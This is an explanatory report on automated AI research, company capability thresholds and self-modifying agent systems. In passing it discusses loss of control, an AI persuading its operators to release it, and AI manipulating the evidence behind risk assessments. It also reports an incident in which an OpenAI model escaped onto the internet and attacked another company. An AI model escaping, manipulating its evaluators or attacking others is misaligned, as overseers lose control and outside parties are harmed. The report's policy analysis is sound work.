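Field and colleagues interviewed 25 participants in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

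Many participants nevertheless shared some of Chollet's doubts. In sixteen interviews, participants were sceptical of explosive growth on technical grounds. Computing power came up as a possible limit in eleven interviews, and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. This fits the later result from Kirgis and colleagues.

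The main split was between researchers at the leading companies, who mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, and academics, who more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. To explain the split, company researchers said they had watched earlier predictions of limits fail, and one student said that academics who raise the subject risk being treated as crackpots. Sceptics pointed out that believers tend to join the companies, which need to impress investors. These explanations may all be true, but they don't settle which side is right.

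The numbers don't represent the whole field either. The team invited 182 people and 25 agreed, ten of whom came through personal networks, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. People who worry about automated AI research were probably more likely to accept. The interviews also predate all the 2026 models.

One professor expected people to become the bottleneck in AI research, after which companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means". The participants disagreed about whether governments should set red lines, limits that would trigger a strong response if an AI system crossed them. One forecaster warned that the more precisely anyone defines such a line, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to mark. Almost all participants, however, wanted companies to be more open about how much of their own research they had automated.

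## The case for measuring capabilities and acting at thresholds

The leading AI companies build all three capabilities and say they take the dangers seriously. Their approach is to test each new model and add safeguards once it reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind's policy, published in May 2024, was the third from a leading company, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

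The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A capability can be harmless at one level and dangerous at a higher one. A model that corrects a line of code threatens nobody, but a model that could replace a company's whole research staff might.
2. Nobody can predict far in advance when a model will reach the dangerous level, but tests can show when one is getting close.
3. Developers should decide beforehand which level calls for which safeguards, while no finished product depends on the answer.
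4. People then get the benefits of models below the threshold, and the safeguards keep the risk low above it.

Acting at capability thresholds works only if the tests give a warning in time and the developer then does what it promised. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests would show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe and open that argument to outside criticism.

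### Thresholds for self-improvement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. Two are about chemical and biological weapons, one is about AI systems in a position to commit catastrophic sabotage, and the fourth is about automated research, which for now means AI research.

Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers it met if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

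- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. The normal rate is whichever is faster: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, or the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
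- Progress seems likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years are worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so a company doubles its rate by achieving that in one year. If its computing power still grows only threefold, its algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. In this example, AI would have to triple the pace of software progress to double the pace overall.

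The February 2026 version described compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. Readers pointed out that this could refer either to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic reworded it in April, and the current policy explains that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because doubling an input doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would conclude this from either an AI agent that is better than human research scientists or several months in which improvements as large as the one from o1 to o3 take a fifth of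 the time they took in 2024.

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model it rates High. For a model it rates Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, and it says it will halt development until it has specified them. OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things, but a company whose progress had doubled could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's Critical level.

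Google DeepMind has separate levels for accelerating and for automating AI research. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, notes that the company's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached.

### Disagreement about manipulation

OpenAI's original framework tracked persuasion. A model would have reached the Critical level if its content could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025.

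OpenAI said it would track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and said it would address persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The newsletter writer thezvi agreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that much of the response to persuasion has to come from society, but said that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook".

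Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if people could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. It told Axios that it had developed new tests, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) still described the level as "exploratory" in March, and kept it when it revised the framework in April.

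Both companies reserve these categories for severe harm, so they mainly disagree about whether manipulation could cause it. OpenAI's criteria give more weight to sudden disasters, but a model might influence millions of people slightly over several years. The ordinary product rules that OpenAI prefers have more time to work when harm is gradual, but only if somebody is measuring it.

Neither company's category quite fits Tegmark's fear that an AI could persuade its own operators to release it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* puts harmful manipulation under misuse, meaning that a person uses the model to influence others. It covers misaligned AI separately, through levels for stealth, situational awareness and machine-learning research.

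Anthropic has no threshold for persuasion, but its recommendations for the whole industry come closer to Tegmark's concern. It warns that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, the AI might manipulate the evidence. People would then be relying partly on a system's own work to decide whether to trust it.

### The European code and the Beijing statement

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on the most capable models names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

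Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists self-improvement as a possible cause, along with an AI creating or improving other AI systems on its own. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI signed the code, so it has to assess this risk for the European market even though its framework no longer tracks persuasion.

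The code also relies on thresholds. Each company defines its own risk levels, which must include at least one its model has not yet reached, and explains what it will do at each. Unlike with a purely voluntary policy, a regulator can examine the result. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Some scientists want outright prohibitions. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes building new systems of similar or greater ability. Others forbid AI to seek undue power or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Another forbids AI to mislead its designers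 or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines, which addresses part of Tegmark's worry about operators.

Under the line on self-improvement, a company could automate almost all its research if a person still approved each new model and gave some help. When Claude writes Anthropic's code, engineers currently approve and direct the work, so it doesn't cross the line. The rule would prevent an AI from improving itself in secret, but it wouldn't limit how fast people allow AI to improve.

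None of these texts sets a threshold for internet access, but three cover it indirectly. Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies only to systems with extensive access to sensitive assets, and the European code lists access to tools as something that can make a model riskier. The Beijing line on copying covers one of the main things an AI might do with an internet connection. A developer that tests a model with few tools may still underestimate what it can do after a customer connects it to more.

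### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR, the testing organisation, agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. It said Anthropic had relied on a weak staff survey, counted one missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

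The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's next report came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. This time the main issue was acceleration. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one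 of the private report's indicators.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. It matters only because the policy sets a threshold at 2, and "less than 2" gives readers a different impression from "about 2". Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

By October the case was stronger. In a separate assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment and had not seen the private evidence. The policy's wording helps her case, because it requires only that AI could plausibly account for a substantial part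 of the doubling.

Anthropic's own position changed between late October and 10 November, in the documents it filed to sell shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
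- On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

A day before the last of these, Anthropic had said in a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because expected progress across several models can meet the threshold.

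A company has good reason to count its expectations about future progress. By the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is finished, so a company that waits for the scores will act late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

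The setting may also have mattered, because a company selling shares can be liable for leaving important risks out of its prospectus. That gives it a reason to disclose a threshold there that it might be slower to announce elsewhere. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic does not have to stop when a model meets the threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, explains that the company then commits to pursuing the goals in its published safety roadmap. These goals include doing ambitious security research and keeping logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of sabotage by staff or other AI systems. Anthropic must also get an outside review of any risk report that covers a model past the threshold and leaves out information readers need to judge it.

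The policy does require a delay if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay must last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or until it loses its lead. When Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed training its next model, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the delay as a choice to improve security and alignment.

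### Who judges the thresholds

One objection is that companies write these thresholds, decide whether their models have met them, and can change them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting a trust that is meant to be financially disinterested.

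Some of the changes were large. Anthropic used to promise to stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor reports that Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026, nine months before it announced that it had met the research threshold. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had loosened its policy in April 2025, when it said it might release a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

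Even a threshold that stays the same can be hard to apply. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked if this did not count as Critical. The threshold could also be read as requiring a more serious kind of vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI has treated a newer model more cautiously, announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities.

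The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but not for self-improvement. It argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because AI companies have huge commercial interests in continuing.

The companies reply that early thresholds are often poorly defined and that nobody should have to keep a flawed one. Anthropic's experience partly supports this, since its April rewording cleared up an ambiguity and a policy that covered only full automation would have missed the acceleration of 2026. This is a good reason to clarify a threshold, but a weaker reason to remove the consequences of reaching it.

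Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument may be correct, but every leading company can make it, and if they all do, no company will stop at a threshold. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion in its policy, which says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

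Outside review has begun on terms set by the companies. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but did neither. METR got much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and controlled its own conclusions, but the assessment discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. If that is true, the evidence the public most needs to judge this threshold is also the most dangerous to publish, so somebody outside the company would have to see it in private and have the authority to act on it.

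## How writing code could speed up AI research

AI progress at a company can double in speed, as it may have at Anthropic by October 2026, even if it can't keep accelerating by itself. Whether it can keep accelerating depends on how much of the research AI can do and how much each improvement helps with the next.

### Which parts of the work are coding

Suppose a researcher thinks a model would learn more from each page of training text if it saw the easy pages first. She writes code to sort the pages and runs experiments on several small models. Then she has to judge whether any improvement is real and will carry over to a much larger model. If she thinks so, her company uses the idea in its next big training run, which can take months.

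Coding ability includes fixing code as well as writing it. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little guidance, and in about two hours it found the debugging setting that had caused the crashes. Finding it would normally have taken two or three days.

An AI that can code can also do much of the experimental work, provided that someone has set the goal and a computer can measure success. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original program is, so these results don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models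 52 times faster.

Judging results and deciding what to do next is less like coding. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. But the researcher had chosen badly at all of these moments. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

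People still choose most of the research questions. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

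Chollet's point about bottlenecks, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, also applies to coding. If coding takes half of a project's time, even instant coding only doubles the project's speed. Anthropic has already run into such a bottleneck, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

### Two feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues model how improvements in AI lead to more improvements. Their model centers on algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. For example, algorithmic efficiency rose about 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, as measured by the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2.

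An elasticity measures the strength of each link in the model. It is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input while other inputs stay the same. If hiring 1 per cent more researchers leads to 0.5 per cent more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5.

The model has two feedback loops. In one, past improvements can directly make new ones easier to find by providing better tools, or harder to find by using up the easy ideas. The elasticity of this loop is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors.

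In the other loop, higher efficiency produces a more capable AI from the same computing power, and that AI finds more improvements. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities of its two links. If 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent of capability raises the number of new improvements by 0.2 per cent, the loop's strength is 0.4.

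Adding the two loops gives the total elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing efficiency. Self-sustaining acceleration requires this total to exceed 1 with staff and computing power held fixed. If efficiency doubles, the rate of new improvements must also double to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate, and must more than double for growth to speed up. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

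| Total elasticity | Rate of new improvements after efficiency doubles | Months taken by four successive doublings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Fizzling out |
| 1 | 2 times as high | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady growth |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as high | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Self-sustaining acceleration |

Progress that fizzles out still continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Steady growth requires a total of exactly 1, which would be a coincidence. The elasticities can also change over time, so progress may accelerate for a while and then slow down.

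### How strong the loop is now

To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three numbers whose product must exceed 1.

The first quantity is the return to research, which compares growth in efficiency with growth in research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and computing power for experiments, so the estimated return is 1.

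The second is the effect of efficiency on capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate the effect at 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency would add about 7 points to a model's score.

The third number is the effect of capability on research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculate how large it would have to be to meet the condition. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15, so each extra point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

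They then roughly estimate the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. This is roughly 0.6 of the 15 per cent per point that the loop needs.

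Cunningham and colleagues think even 9 per cent is too high. Staff probably overestimated their gains, and labour is only one input to research. The staff were also describing Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Its calculation assumes that better algorithms and more computing power raise capability in the same way, and the result depends heavily on how fast efficiency has grown. The paper lists other estimates of that growth, from 2.5 times a year for pre-training the largest models to ten times a year for the whole process. With the other inputs unchanged, the lower figure would raise the threshold to about 18 per cent, and the higher one would reduce it to about 7 per cent, which the estimated gain would already exceed. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and says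 that a substantial acceleration can't be ruled out.

The 9 per cent is also an average since early 2025, and the authors think the gain per point is rising. They point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that its researchers find them much more useful. In an extreme case, where the first 8 of the 16 points added nothing and the last 8 produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 19 per cent per point, well over the threshold.

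In a feedback loop at 0.6, each gain leads to another 0.6 times as large. If people outside the loop produce a gain of 10 per cent, the loop adds roughly 6 per cent, then 3.6, and so on, for a total of about 25 per cent. AI could therefore more than double the rate of progress without making it self-sustaining, because progress would still depend on companies adding staff and chips.

### Better workers and more of them

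In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates two things that matter for coding but that a single measure of capability would combine: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. Tadepalli argues that neither can replace the other, just as no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

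Self-sustaining acceleration requires fast enough progress in both the range of tasks AI can do and the work it does per unit of computing power. If AI can't take on new tasks, the tasks left to people eventually limit the speed of progress, and if it doesn't become more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. Tadepalli gives each kind of progress a score that must exceed 1, and estimates 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for the work done per unit of computing power.

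Both estimates are very uncertain. He ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. In 49 per cent of them, both scores exceeded 1. He warns that this is not the probability of an acceleration, because the inputs are noisy and mostly describe past AI development. His firmer result is that the cost of running AI is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower score in 80 per cent of the simulations. His model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments.

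*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen if AI did all AI research. Based on estimates from three areas of the field, it suggests that progress would accelerate, with its pace rising tenfold within about a year and a half if nothing else got in the way. The group, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks AI's help is still too weak to trigger this but is probably getting close.

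### Judgement, experiments and data

Human judgement can limit the loop because an AI that writes code quickly may write a lot of code that nobody wants. METR's *Notes* report that, in a March 2026 study, the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the changes that recent agents had written and that had passed automatic tests.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a coding agent to a robot that quickly picks the low apples but cannot reach the rest. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment consistent with this, in which an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agent found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People keep finding improvements for longer, at an estimated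 labour cost of $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement. The agent's result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about how far agents can get.

Computing power for experiments is harder to replace with code. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

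Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this limit with ten years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their model implies that more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, unless experiments have to grow along with the largest models, in which case extra labour is of little use without more computing power. Small experiments are much cheaper, but Chan and colleagues note that they may reveal little about what works at full size.

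Past progress gives some reason for pessimism, because many improvements have helped large models much more than small ones. But companies may have found these improvements because they were building ever larger models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI with a fixed supply of chips might look for methods that work well on small training runs instead.

AI that writes code can partly make up for a shortage of training data. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. But AI can write simulators and tests for a model to practise on, and the model can learn from the attempts that succeed. *From AGI to ASI* describes a related method, in which a model uses extra computing power to improve its answers and its developers train the next model on the results. Training repeatedly on unfiltered AI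 output can make models worse, so the method needs a way to pick out the good answers. A computer can often check code, but checking an answer in biology may take a slow laboratory experiment.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI might therefore get much better at improving AI without getting much better at other work. For example, it could keep finding faster ways to train models and still be poor at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues call abilities that help improve algorithms narrow capabilities, and abilities useful in the wider economy broad capabilities. Only narrow capabilities have to improve for recursive self-improvement to continue.

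Some evidence supports this pattern. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Companies had deliberately trained their models in those subjects, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Even narrow progress can come in short bursts, but the parts of the work that AI can't improve limit the total gain. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that cost to almost nothing, the total would never fall below $50 million. Some improvements also have a built-in limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed.

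A narrow acceleration might still become a broad one. While trying to raise a benchmark score, an AI could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help them with almost everything. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible but expect a narrow acceleration to come first.

### Delay and harder problems

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder the remaining problems have become. He expresses this as a number much like the reproduction number of an infection. As in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, gains grow from one development cycle to the next only if the number is above 1.

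Only improvements that make it into the next model count. Suppose an advance could raise research productivity by 30 per cent, but half of that gain is lost in review and testing, and the remaining problems are 10 per cent harder. The ratio of the productivity gain to the added difficulty is then 15 ÷ 10, or 1.5.

In Burtsev's basic model, more money and staff make each cycle more productive but don't change this number. So fast progress doesn't prove that AI is driving its own improvement, because a company could just be spending more. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices, since the first gains are small. Companies that learn from one another can pass 1 together even if none would alone. If each of two companies gets back 0.7 of an improvement from its own work and another 0.4 through its rival, the combined figure is 1.1.

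The delay between making an improvement and using it in research limits the speed of the whole process. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, gains can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year (1.5 × 1.5), however much the company spends. A three-month cycle would raise the limit to about fivefold.

Ord calls this delay the generation time and uses it to correct a common prediction. In the table's last row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that efficiency would reach infinity in about 41 months. Ord shows that this can't happen unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Training runs of three months or more keep it from shrinking that far, although companies can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained.

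Harder problems can end an acceleration. As the easy ideas run out, Burtsev's number falls below 1, and it stays there unless someone finds a new approach with easy ideas left to find. This effect can be large. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. *From AGI to ASI* argues, however, that a company could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work. The extra researchers would help with the thinking, but they would still have to share the chips left for experiments.

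### What coding ability can do by itself

Tegmark was right to call coding a first step, because an AI that could not write code could hardly do AI research. Coding lets AI carry out a researcher's ideas, run experiments with a clear score, and reduce the compute needed to train and run models. The reduction in compute matters most in Tadepalli's model, because the same chips can then run more AI workers.

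An AI can be good at writing code without knowing which questions are worth asking or which results to trust, and it still needs chips. Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even without good judgement, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People would then spend their time choosing the direction of much more work.

AI that writes code could speed up research a great deal. But if people always had to do 5 per cent of the work at their present speed, even perfect coding could make research at most 20 times faster. To go beyond that, AI would have to take over some of the judgement too.

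## Systems that rewrite their own code

The most literal form of Tegmark's warning is a program that edits itself. Researchers have built several such programs since 2025. All improved at first, but most of the gains soon shrank or became rarer.

### What a system can edit

A coding agent can change its scaffold in minutes and test the result the same day, because the scaffold is ordinary software. A better scaffold might give the model a more precise editing tool or a second attempt at a failed task, but it doesn't change the model itself.

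Training code is the software that produces a model's weights. A change to it has no effect until somebody uses it to train a model. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company with a research group devoted to recursive self-improvement, reports an early example from 2024, in which a language model invented DiscoPOP, a method for training language models towards the answers people prefer.

The weights have no labels explaining what each one does. Developers normally change them only through training, but in two experiments published in November 2026, models wrote programs that changed their weights directly.

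### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a real AI system. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a coding test.

Their system begins with one simple agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. It then repeats four steps:

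1. A fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming problems, ten at first and more if it does well.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

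Keeping weaker agents helps because a change that lowers the score can lead to a higher score later. The best agent's line of descent includes two such drops.

After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test built from real faults in open-source software, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Useful changes included viewing files by line and making several attempts at a problem, then having another model choose the best attempt.

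These gains carried over to new tasks and to a different model. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot without any practice on that benchmark. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench problems and the improved one solved 59.5 per cent.

When the researchers let only the original agent do the editing, progress tapered off sooner. This is some evidence of recursion, because it suggests that the improved agents were better editors. But no agent could change the language model, the test, or the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. The team postponed rewriting the training code because training a model takes so much computing power. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to make changes.

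### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a similar search to improve other programs instead of itself. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the process. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is software that scores programs automatically. Language models propose changes, the evaluator scores the results, and the best working programs go into a database that supplies examples for the next round.

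Google DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to the computers and software behind its own models, and *ResearchGym* (2026) lists the reported gains. Better scheduling recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's data-centre computing power. AlphaEvolve also made one of the low-level programs used to train Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. It sped up FlashAttention, a standard component of language models, by up to 32.5 per cent. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so Gemini helped shorten the training of its own successors.

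This feedback is real but weak. If each discovery cut training time by another 1 per cent, Google would need 69 to halve it.

People also did much of the work around the search. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small programs that monitor a model's internal signals. One large run tried about 2,500 designs. A typical project began with a small run. The researchers then had to find out why results on fresh data lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was raising, and fix the problem before starting a larger run.

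### Agents that rewrite their scaffolds

A Chinese survey published by Huxiu, *递归自我改进* (2026), rates self-improvement on a scale from human-led research to a complete loop that keeps getting better at improving itself. It places most current evidence in the middle, where agents change their own scaffolds, and finds only isolated cases of models changing themselves.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the scaffold of an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a higher score. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, the last at the 85th attempt. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that company engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

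The gains carried over to four outside tests, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. The final agent equalled or beat the human-built one on all four, although an agent from the middle of the run beat the final one on two. The recursion in AIDE² was limited, because the human-built agent proposed the rewrites throughout the eight-day run and the agents it improved did none of the editing.

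In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) tried to improve an agent without testing it on programming tasks along the way. Their system, ELITE, makes seven copies of an agent's code in each round and adds a different improvement to each. Simple checks remove any copy that doesn't run. The language model then reads the remaining copies and combines the compatible improvements into one new version.

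In one ten-round run, ELITE accepted five new versions. The first raised the agent's score from 60 to 81.7 per cent on 60 problems from SWE-bench Pro. The other four together added 5 points, or three more problems solved. In an experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 and a different starting scaffold, the gains were spread more evenly, and the score rose from 71.7 to 83.3 per cent over six accepted versions.

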